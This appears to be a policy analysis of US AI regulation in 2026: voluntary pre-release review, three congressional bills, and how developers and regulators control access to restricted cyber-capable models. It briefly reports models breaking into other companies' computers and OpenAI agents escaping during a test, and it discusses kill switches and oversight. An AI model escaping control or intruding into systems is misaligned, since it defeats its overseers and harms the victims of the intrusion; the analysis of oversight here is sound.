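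Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends on about 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in three areas, including "model control and accountability". The phrase could include controlling who has access to models, but it could equally mean keeping models from acting beyond their instructions.

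On 3 December the force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

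The order of these deadlines is a weakness. Companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor can report full compliance with a weak one. The auditors could still be valuable if they get wide access and publish what they find, but the public commitments listed on 3 December include neither.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

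Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the review is "voluntary" in name only. He writes that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step creates one. The government used export controls against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to hold back GPT-5.6 and waited for permission to release it widely.

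At the end of June, Stratfor called the events a shift to licensing. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

Licensing normally means an activity is forbidden until an authority permits it, and the authority can enforce its conditions. On paper, the review meets neither requirement, because a developer may release a model without telling anyone and the order contains no penalty. Conner's claim is about practice, so it depends on whether developers believe the government will punish them for releasing a model without permission.

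In late June they had good reason to believe it, because Anthropic had just lost two models overnight. OpenAI may have had other motives for giving up its planned launch, such as wanting to win government contracts or sharing some of the officials' concerns about the model. But Altman's complaint makes it hard to believe that OpenAI would have chosen the delay on its own.

The claim is persuasive for June and July, but the evidence since August is much weaker and leaves it unproven. Both of Conner's main examples happened before the framework existed. Nobody outside the process can tell whether companies held later models for approval or just found it convenient to show them to the government.

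The system also gives developers less protection than licensing does. An authority usually needs a reason and a procedure to revoke a licence, but a developer under this system may have to ask for permission without being able to rely on it, as Anthropic apparently found with Fable.

Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that its action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But he worries about officials making these decisions without review. He gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be difficult to detect because the government has not published its criteria or a list of partners.

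### What happens if a developer refuses?

The order sets no penalty for refusing a review under the framework, and no developer has publicly refused one, so the consequences are uncertain. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have made reviews mandatory without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt to do so.

"Immediately" looks optimistic because the export order ended in June before any court had ruled on it. Even without a licensing law, the government can put pressure on a company if it can use another power for long enough to spoil a launch. De Mooy also mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defence.

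OpenAI's decision shows how effective such pressure can be. OpenAI lost 12 days of general sales by waiting. Counting only lost days, refusing would have been the better choice unless the chance of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's was above two-thirds. But on 26 June nobody knew how long Anthropic's shutdown would last, and an export order also carries criminal penalties and may cut off customers who already depend on a model. A cautious company would therefore have waited even if it thought a shutdown fairly unlikely.

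De Mooy suggests that the government could let companies advertise that a model had completed the review. Banks and hospitals might then ask for a completed review before buying, which would make it a condition of doing business without a government order.

The executive order creates no right of appeal and states that it gives nobody a right enforceable in court against the United States. A developer could still challenge a binding act under other laws, as Anthropic's customer Legion did with the export order. An informal request is much harder to challenge, because the company has agreed to it and there may be no written decision for a judge to examine. De Mooy would require the government to give written reasons, removing only real secrets, and to allow an appeal to a different government authority.

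### Does anyone check security against unauthorised access?

No public evidence shows that the review examines how well a developer controls access to its model. The classified tests measure what the model can do, so a model could complete the review even if a contractor's old password still gave access to it.

The order's "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" requirements apply to the government's own access during the 30 days and protect the developer from careless officials. Its opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the part on frontier models does not require anyone to protect the weights. The unpublished framework may go further, although Axios' account of its intended contents lists the same requirements for the same purpose.

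The order's section on crime doesn't fill this gap either. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as one of the order's three main aims. Prosecutors might be able to use the same computer-crime laws against someone who breaks into a model, but only after somebody has noticed the break-in.

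The September accord is more promising, because a company's "robust internal controls" could include the management of accounts and vendors. According to a machine-written summary on The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the accord includes protections against "unintended system access". This more likely refers to models accessing systems than to people accessing models, because the accord followed a summer in which models broke into other companies' computers. Whether an auditor checks who can access a model will probably depend on what each company asks it to examine.

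The review would probably not have stopped the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, which came through a contract worker's account. It may even add to the risk, because government testers and then trusted partners get access to a model before its general release, and each group adds more accounts and more people who might share them. The order addresses the insider risk among officials but sets no similar requirement for the partners.

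## What would the bills before Congress change?

Three bills before Congress would let the Commerce Department block dangerous AI models under rules written for that purpose, instead of relying on voluntary review or export law. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July.

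*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who tests models and whether a developer needs permission to release one.

The table also includes the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced with Trahan. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. A dash means the Transformer guide does not cover that point.

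| | FRONTIER Act (July) | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Advanced models; threshold – | Advanced models; threshold – | Frontier models; threshold – |
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
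| Approval before release | Not needed | No binding federal safety standards | Needed | Models must meet government standards |
| Who can halt a model | Commerce Secretary, on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, if the model is dangerous | Commerce Secretary, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | – | – | Civil penalties, and liability for some harm |
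| Appeals | A hearing in the department, then a federal court | – | – | – |
| Start | Emergency power at once, most duties within about a year | – | – | Emergency power almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Blocked in three areas | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### How the July bill would work

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out step by step how an agency would stop a model and how the developer could contest that, which any law of this kind has to settle. Larger developers would have more duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it by the time of release and report critical safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a public safety framework and a yearly outside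 audit.

Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private firm licensed by the government to assess AI developers. The yearly audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are good enough.

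"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This is a loose standard. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass easily, because its expected loss is $10 billion. Many people would not accept that chance, especially those who would suffer the loss without sharing in the benefits.

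The bill also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, the bill could fail to cover dangerous models within a few years. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that took 5 × 10²⁵, which the bill would not cover.

To halt a model, the Commerce Secretary first issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too imminent. The order must describe what creates the risk and what would end the restriction. A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days and can continue only if the Secretary makes a new finding.

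If Lutnick had issued the 12 June 2026 order against Anthropic under these rules, Commerce would have had to send Congress a copy within three days. Instead, members wrote on 18 June to ask for the reasons. Anthropic could have applied at once for a hearing, seen all the information Lutnick relied on, and expected a decision by 12 July. Lutnick would have had the burden of showing that the evidence supported the order.

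But Anthropic would still not have reached a judge in time, because the bill keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. The real order ended after 18 days, and a provisional one could have run until 27 July. A Secretary could therefore deliberately spoil a launch without ever defending the decision in court. The bill's quick hearing is a weak substitute for court review because the person who conducts it works for the Secretary.

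The bill would also have complicated Anthropic's best argument, that eight other models could produce the same exploit. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so lawyers could dispute which clause matters more.

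The emergency section would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The section appears to respond to the events of June, but Commerce could claim that Lutnick's letter rested on a different ground, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The bill partly addresses this by covering any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, so a judge could look beyond an order's stated ground. It does less about informal pressure, because a developer that agrees to wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, has no order to challenge.

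### Permission or a power to stop

The MONITOR Act is a true licensing scheme, because a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model would go on sale unless the Secretary intervened. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers produce 14 models a year and a regulator can properly examine only 10. The other four would wait under a licence requirement, but would go on sale without a proper examination if the regulator had only a power to stop them.

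A licence therefore protects the public better when the regulator is weak, as long as the regulator doesn't approve models carelessly to clear the queue. It also gives developers a reason to want the regulator to have enough staff. But defenders would have to wait for the same tools, and the 54 security professionals who objected to the June shutdown would probably object to a long queue too.

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That description fits the administration's approach in June and July better than its approach since. A statute could also give developers a formal decision, with reasons, that they could challenge.

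Schiff's own account of the problem emphasises inspection more. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies to test a model before the developer used it, even internally. The present review comes just before launch, so it doesn't cover earlier internal use. Earlier testing might have revealed the danger before the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI's agents were already in a test when they escaped.

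The SAFE draft would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues argue that this would, in practice, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This power is much broader than what is needed to deal with a leaked password, and it may make the bill harder to pass.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Without binding standards, a developer may not know what would lead the government to block its model. But fixed standards for cyber ability go out of date quickly, as UK AISI found with its Zero Energy network. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the procedure in law and updating the tests separately.

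### Two weeks of unapproved use

Suppose people the developer never approved use a restricted model through a contractor's account for two weeks, and nobody finds any harm. This is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview in April.

**What must the developer report?** Under the July FRONTIER Act, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody gets hurt. The developer must report it within 72 hours of having enough information to reasonably believe it happened. That would close a large gap in California's law, which treats stolen weights as an incident only after a death or injury. The change began in the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft behind the bill, which also did not require actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

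But the April group never held the weights, so its access would probably fall outside this category. The bill also lists "loss of control" of a model without defining it. The term seems to mean a model escaping its developer, because the section on state law refers to "loss of control over a deployed model" separately from access to weights. The developer would therefore probably have no duty to report, though a lawyer could argue that two weeks of use by strangers is a loss of control.

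Even so, the bill would require a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report an incident. In April, that might have been more useful than requiring Anthropic to report, since the company may have learned of the access from journalists. Officials would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public.

The SAFE draft also includes incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Whether the April access would count depends on how the final text defines an incident. If the sponsors copy the definition in the state laws or the July bill, it probably won't. The same is true of Trahan's revision and of any reporting duty under the MONITOR Act.

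**Could the government suspend the model?** The July bill allows this only if there is a present or approaching catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. Hobbyists building websites don't create that danger. The Secretary could argue that criminals might have used the same open route, and the bill counts help with a "cyber weapon", another term it leaves undefined. That argument is weak if the developer has already closed the account, because the Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed.

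If an order were justified, it could be much narrower than the one in June. The bill allows Commerce to restrict particular people or "channels of access", and to make an order depend on whether specified security measures are in place. For example, Commerce could suspend one contractor's access until it had secured its accounts, while every hospital and software company kept using the model.

The SAFE draft's emergency power applies to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", so the result would probably be similar. The MONITOR Act could lead to a different result if approval came with conditions on who may use the model. Two weeks of unapproved use would break those conditions, and the regulator might be able to act without proving that a catastrophe was near. A licence based only on the model's abilities would not help.

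The July bill's definition of "deployment" excludes giving a model to an outside firm mainly so that the firm can evaluate it. The April group gained access through such a firm. A licensing law with the same definition could leave evaluation firms outside the licence, although their staff may have some of the earliest access to a model.

**Who would be liable?** Under the July bill, unauthorised access alone would not make anyone liable. A large developer would have to follow its own published framework, so it could be fined if it had promised to control contractors' accounts and failed. A developer that had made no such promise would be less likely to be fined, because the framework must cover the security of model weights but not who may send requests to the model. An ordinary contractor would have no duties under the bill.

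The bill would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes involving models they have assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. If a verifier was careless with its passwords and criminals used them for an attack that cost $2 billion, the owners of the damaged property could not sue the verifier. Some immunity is reasonable for an honest misjudgement about a model, since few firms would otherwise take on the work, but it is hard to see why it should cover poor security.

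The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability would not apply to the April case, because the model did what its users asked and no third party was harmed. It is less clear whether it would apply if an intruder told the model to attack a hospital. The intruder would have intended the attack but the developer would not, so the hospital's claim would depend on whose intention counts.

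### Who would do the testing?

All these schemes need people who can assess a frontier model, and few people can. In its June paper on the AI companies' own proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that a pre-release testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. This supports the SAFE draft's approach, as long as Congress pays for the staff.

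*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports private verifiers over simply funding CAISI to run the tests. It argues that "the tests don't exist yet" and that competing firms might invent them faster than one agency. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that verifiers would have to build a reputation, because no developer wants to hire one that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

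A thorough verifier may well be slow and expensive, so a developer that chooses its own verifier has some reason to choose a lenient one, and competition could make this worse. The July bill has good defences against this. Verifiers must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for changes to a completed report. Commerce may order another assessment to check the findings. It must also revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

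These defences work only if Commerce can recognise a poor assessment, which takes much the same skill as carrying out a good one. The government therefore still needs some testers of its own, though private verifiers can reduce the number. The Foundation for American Innovation seems to accept this, since it also wants a strong measurement capability inside the government.

Industry objects for another reason. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice warning that the June draft's audits and data-sharing could expose "trade secrets and private records". The danger to the models themselves seems greater, because mandatory verification would create more firms like the one the April group used to gain access, each with its own staff and subcontractors.

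The July bill does not expressly require verifiers to control who uses their accounts. It entitles them to see unredacted records and systems, and lets developers impose security rules on them only if those rules are narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Commerce could add this requirement to its licensing rules, and probably should before any verifier starts work. Government evaluators would need similar rules, as UK AISI's accident in July showed.

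### The 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is its timing. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, most of its duties would begin around 1 September 2028. Anthropic released four generations of its strongest models between April and November 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more in the 18 months between the Act's passage and the start of those duties.

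The July FRONTIER Act might not have been much faster at getting developers to hire verifiers, where speed mattered most. It gave Commerce up to 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the largest developers then had a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. If Commerce took all 180 days and issued that licence the day it finished the rules, those developers could have waited almost 18 months after the law passed.

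Some delay is unavoidable because new rules need public consultation, evaluators need security clearances and training, and test networks take time to build. UK AISI took five months to build one. A regulator that starts too soon may also approve models using poor tests, which could be worse than no approval because customers would rely on the regulator's decision.

But reporting does not have to wait for any of this, because a developer can report stolen weights or unauthorised use to a small office with a secure inbox. New York's 72-hour rule begins less than six months after the July bill appeared. Congress could start reporting duties within weeks of passage and leave the testing until later.

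For most of 18 months, the Commerce Secretary would have the power to halt a model but neither the new standards nor the embedded evaluators to help decide when to use it. Officials were in much the same position in June 2026, which led to an argument about one jailbreak that nobody had an agreed way to measure. Even a crude temporary standard for emergency orders would help.

### State law and the Illinois audits

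Some states already require much of what these bills would. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is also the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

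The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill's sponsors wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

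This ban covered state rules on reporting any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", but the federal duties meant to replace those rules applied only to the few kinds of incident listed in the bill. A state could not have required a report of two weeks of unapproved use, and federal law probably wouldn't have required one either. The June draft had a similar weakness. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping limits on state law would make it do more harm than good.

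The three current bills do not override stronger state laws, which solves this problem but creates some duplication. A developer could face an Illinois audit and a federal assessment in the same year. The two would overlap if both checked whether the company had followed its own framework, but a federal evaluator's tests of the model would not duplicate that check.

The simplest remedy would be to let one audit count for both governments where their requirements overlap. Two audits would probably cost little for a company that spends billions on development, and the great advantage of the state audits is that the law requiring them has already passed. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act next March with its present delay, auditors in Illinois could be at work months before most federal duties began.

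### Other proposals

**The AI Kill Switch Act**, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off two models for everyone within hours. The bill would ensure that other developers could do the same, but a switch on a developer's servers would not disable a stolen copy of the weights.

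**The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act** may be more useful against unauthorised access. Schiff introduced it in July with Republican Senator Jim Banks and two House members. It would let AI companies share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Mercor, the start-up whose data breach helped the April group find Mythos Preview, worked with several AI developers. A warning from one of them could have helped the others check their systems.

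**A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders** would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The pause would stop new models from adding to the danger, but would not by itself make existing restricted models more secure.

**Anthropic's own draft bill** leaked in October. A spokesperson told AFP that it would require testing, transparency, independent evaluation and "a robust security program" (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). A general security duty could cover contractors' accounts, which a duty to protect model weights does not. But Hashim argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft is much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder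 to stop a dangerous release than it is today. If that is right, the draft would be hard to reconcile with the company's call in June for a government power to block releases.

### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that have not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse with the current Congress. With a month left, a major law looks unlikely, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the election. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, mention one that the Republican Senator John Thune was reportedly preparing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but a deal appeared to be a long way off.

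Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

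Trump's position is hard to predict. He has attacked lawmakers for wanting to regulate the industry, but the accord he signed in September leaves open the possibility that its promises will one day become law. Some Republicans in Congress are willing to act. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee on energy and commerce, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

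Although the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three main bills, it is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte in early December. If Obernolte joined the revised FRONTIER Act, it would probably become the easier bill to pass, but he might ask to restore the limits on state law.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders oppose new panels that would take over part of their work. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres weighed heavily on more than half of voters, which puts pressure on both parties. But the poll is weak evidence of support for any of these bills, because a voter worried about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on licensing.

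A narrower law seems more likely than full licensing, because state law already includes incident reports and outside audits, and several large developers support some version of them. Such a law could cover the April case if it listed unauthorised use of a restricted model as a reportable incident. States may act first, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments in November.

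## How could a regulator supervise who uses a restricted model?

Most of the powers in these bills concern whether a developer may release a model. After release, much of the danger depends on who uses the model and how well they guard their accounts, as April's unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contract worker showed. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports government review before release and calls for a more informal review to continue afterwards, with academics and non-profit groups taking part. A regulator with licensing powers could go further by setting conditions on the use of a restricted model and inspecting the companies that must meet them.

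### Protecting the weights

RAND defines five security levels for model weights, according to which attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

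A licence could require one of these levels. At level 3, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At level 4, hardware also limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in 33 minutes at 1 gigabyte a second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and cheap, while others thought they would do little except obstruct legitimate work.

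Level 5 is not yet a realistic condition for a model on sale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the measures needed to stop an operation with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. Its goal is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. But the design keeps the model on a network with no outside connections, which suits a laboratory using a model internally, not a company serving customers over the internet. A regulator that demanded level 5 for Mythos now would in effect ban the service. Requiring level 3 at once and setting a deadline for level 4 seems more sensible.

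An inspector can check that the required equipment is there, but hiring skilled people to try to steal the weights is more informative. The protection mainly burdens the developer's researchers, who have to work more slowly, though customers may also face higher prices. It fails if someone has left a less secure copy elsewhere. It also doesn't cover the know-how behind a model, which an employee can sometimes pass on in a short conversation (RAND, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). It would not have stopped the April group, which didn't need the weights.

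### Vetting customers, staff and contractors

Vetting customers keeps out people who can't show a legitimate reason for access. A regulator could check the vetting by sampling approved applications and asking for the evidence behind each.

The burden falls most heavily on small and new firms. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation can get the middle tier of Anthropic's scheme only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work, so such a firm has to wait out its first year however skilled its staff are.

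Vetting can also fail because an honest company employs a dishonest person or the developer makes a mistake. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It hasn't said how many there were or how long they had access. Its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, says these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

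Staff at the developer need vetting too, because they can do more damage than any customer. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers, from basic background checks to interviews with the employee and their references, with two people present for the most sensitive work. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out foreign spies or would need the government's help. These checks reduce employees' privacy and could delay hiring by months.

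Contracts are the usual tool for supervising contractors. Under OpenAI's terms for business customers, only the customer's own staff may use the restricted service. The customer must report suspected unauthorised use immediately. If a third party sues over a breach of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses without limit.

These terms are strict, but they bind only the companies that sign them, and a developer may not want to enforce them against a valuable customer. The April group gained access through one of Anthropic's contractors, not a customer, so the customer terms might not have applied to that firm. A regulator could require the same duties in every contract that gives access to a restricted model, including contracts with evaluators and their subcontractors. The regulator would also need the right to inspect those firms, because the developer may know little about their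 staff.

### Named people and approved devices

People can share a password with a whole chat channel, but a physical security key is harder to share because the user must have it at hand to log in. The key also won't work on a fake website. OpenAI requires every individual in its programme to use one. Anyone who turns off the required protection can lose access and must verify their identity again.

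Developers can automatically check some rules, such as limits on the number of users. If an organisation in one of Anthropic's two higher tiers exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra people. But Anthropic's customers only have to attest that they do background checks and use company-controlled devices. An inspector should spend more time on these promises than on limits the software already enforces.

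The main drawback for users is the risk of locking themselves out. OpenAI makes users wait 48 hours to recover an account with a backup code, and a person who loses every key and code may never regain access. Two days without the tool could be serious during a cyberattack, so a hospital would need several approved users.

None of these measures stops a willing insider, who can log in and type requests for a friend. They might still have hindered the April group, whose members seem to have shared one person's permission over the internet. Also tying the account to one approved computer would have made that sharing harder.

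### What to record, and for how long

Logs help a developer discover misuse and find out what an intruder obtained. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why checking each request separately isn't enough. A careful attacker can spread the work over many sessions and accounts, so the developer has to keep the logs long enough to compare them.

Cloud companies can enforce a rule that customers share data with a model's developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks certain models until the customer switches on this sharing. A regulator can test such a rule by trying to use the model with sharing turned off.

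Anthropic normally deletes retained data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. That is long enough to investigate a case like April's if someone discovers it within a few weeks. But if an intruder gained access on 1 March and nobody noticed until 30 May, most records from the first 60 days would be gone. Keeping everything for a year would be risky too, because requests to a model that finds software flaws may contain a company's private code and a list of its unfixed weaknesses. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the text after 30 days but keep a record of the account, device, time and amount of use for a year.

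Banks and hospitals often can't let an outside company store their data. Anthropic is therefore introducing a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still searches them for misuse but sends its warnings to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them.

This solves a privacy problem but weakens the check on insiders. If someone on a bank's security team misuses the model, the warning may go to that person or their colleagues. A regulator could let the bank keep the text but still require the software to notify Anthropic that a serious warning exists.

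### Inspection and cutting off access

Developers already publish safety frameworks, but these are a poor basis for inspection. A regulator would find it hard to establish that a company had broken a promise to take a measure "as appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores involve some subjective judgement and measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct.

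A licence should therefore contain duties that someone can test, such as disabling a contractor's account within an hour of the contract ending. An inspector can choose twenty former contractors at random and check whether any of their accounts still work. Unannounced visits would make it harder to hide or fix lapses beforehand. Inspections take up staff time and let more people see sensitive systems, so inspectors would need to follow the same login rules as everyone else. They can also give false confidence, because an account that is secure during an inspection may not be secure a few days later.

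Developers also need to be able to cut off some users without cutting off everybody, which Anthropic could not do in June. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a more precise approach. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one suspicious user, after warnings and a human review. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation. Customers who can't wait out the seven-day suspension can appeal, which matters because the system sometimes flags legitimate security work.

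A regulator should make developers practise shutting off compromised accounts. It could create a test account, tell the developer that a criminal has taken it over, and time how long the developer takes to disable it everywhere. The exercise would have to include cloud companies that resell the model, since an account closed in one place may still work in another.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google control access

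All three companies already impose some of these conditions on customers who want to use their models for advanced security work. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red, and OpenAI requires further approval for its specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Google launched its programme in September with more than 650 partners, according to *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out the programme's rules.

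| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red, and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | No public tiers |
| Individuals | Lowest tier only | Blue only, with rare exceptions | Programme aimed at organisations |
| Identity checks | Photo ID for individuals, business records for organisations | Identity checks for individuals, a separate review for organisations | Background checks on organisations |
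| Login | Phishing-resistant login in every tier from 15 December | Physical key for individuals, approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Phishing-resistant login for each user |
| Users | Up to 75 in Red Team and 25 in Specialized | Approved staff and projects | Internal security teams, whose use the customer must track |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Not allowed under Daybreak | No sharing or resale |

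Individual applicants to OpenAI have to pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Anthropic's tiers differ only in their safeguards, while OpenAI's also differ in which models they include. For Blue users, OpenAI keeps the ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its newest and strongest general model, and even Red customers need extra approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. An intruder in a Blue account would still have to get past Astra's ordinary safeguards, while an intruder in one of Anthropic's Defense accounts would have Mythos with some of its safeguards already relaxed. OpenAI's lowest tier therefore looks safer, though it may also be less useful to defenders.

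Google publishes the least detail, so its scheme is harder to judge, but its checks aren't necessarily weaker. Apart from the US government's role in Anthropic's top tier, none of these public rules provides for an outside body to check the company's decisions. The rules also don't mention a company telling the other two when it removes a customer for misuse. A regulator could keep a shared list of such removals, as long as people could see and challenge their own entries.

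### Should a model's abilities decide its tier?

In February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues proposed a different kind of tier in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argued that criminals will get AI hacking tools anyway, so defenders should build such tools first and learn from them. Developers would test each version of a model on standard measures of offensive ability and assign it to a tier, which would determine where and how it could operate.

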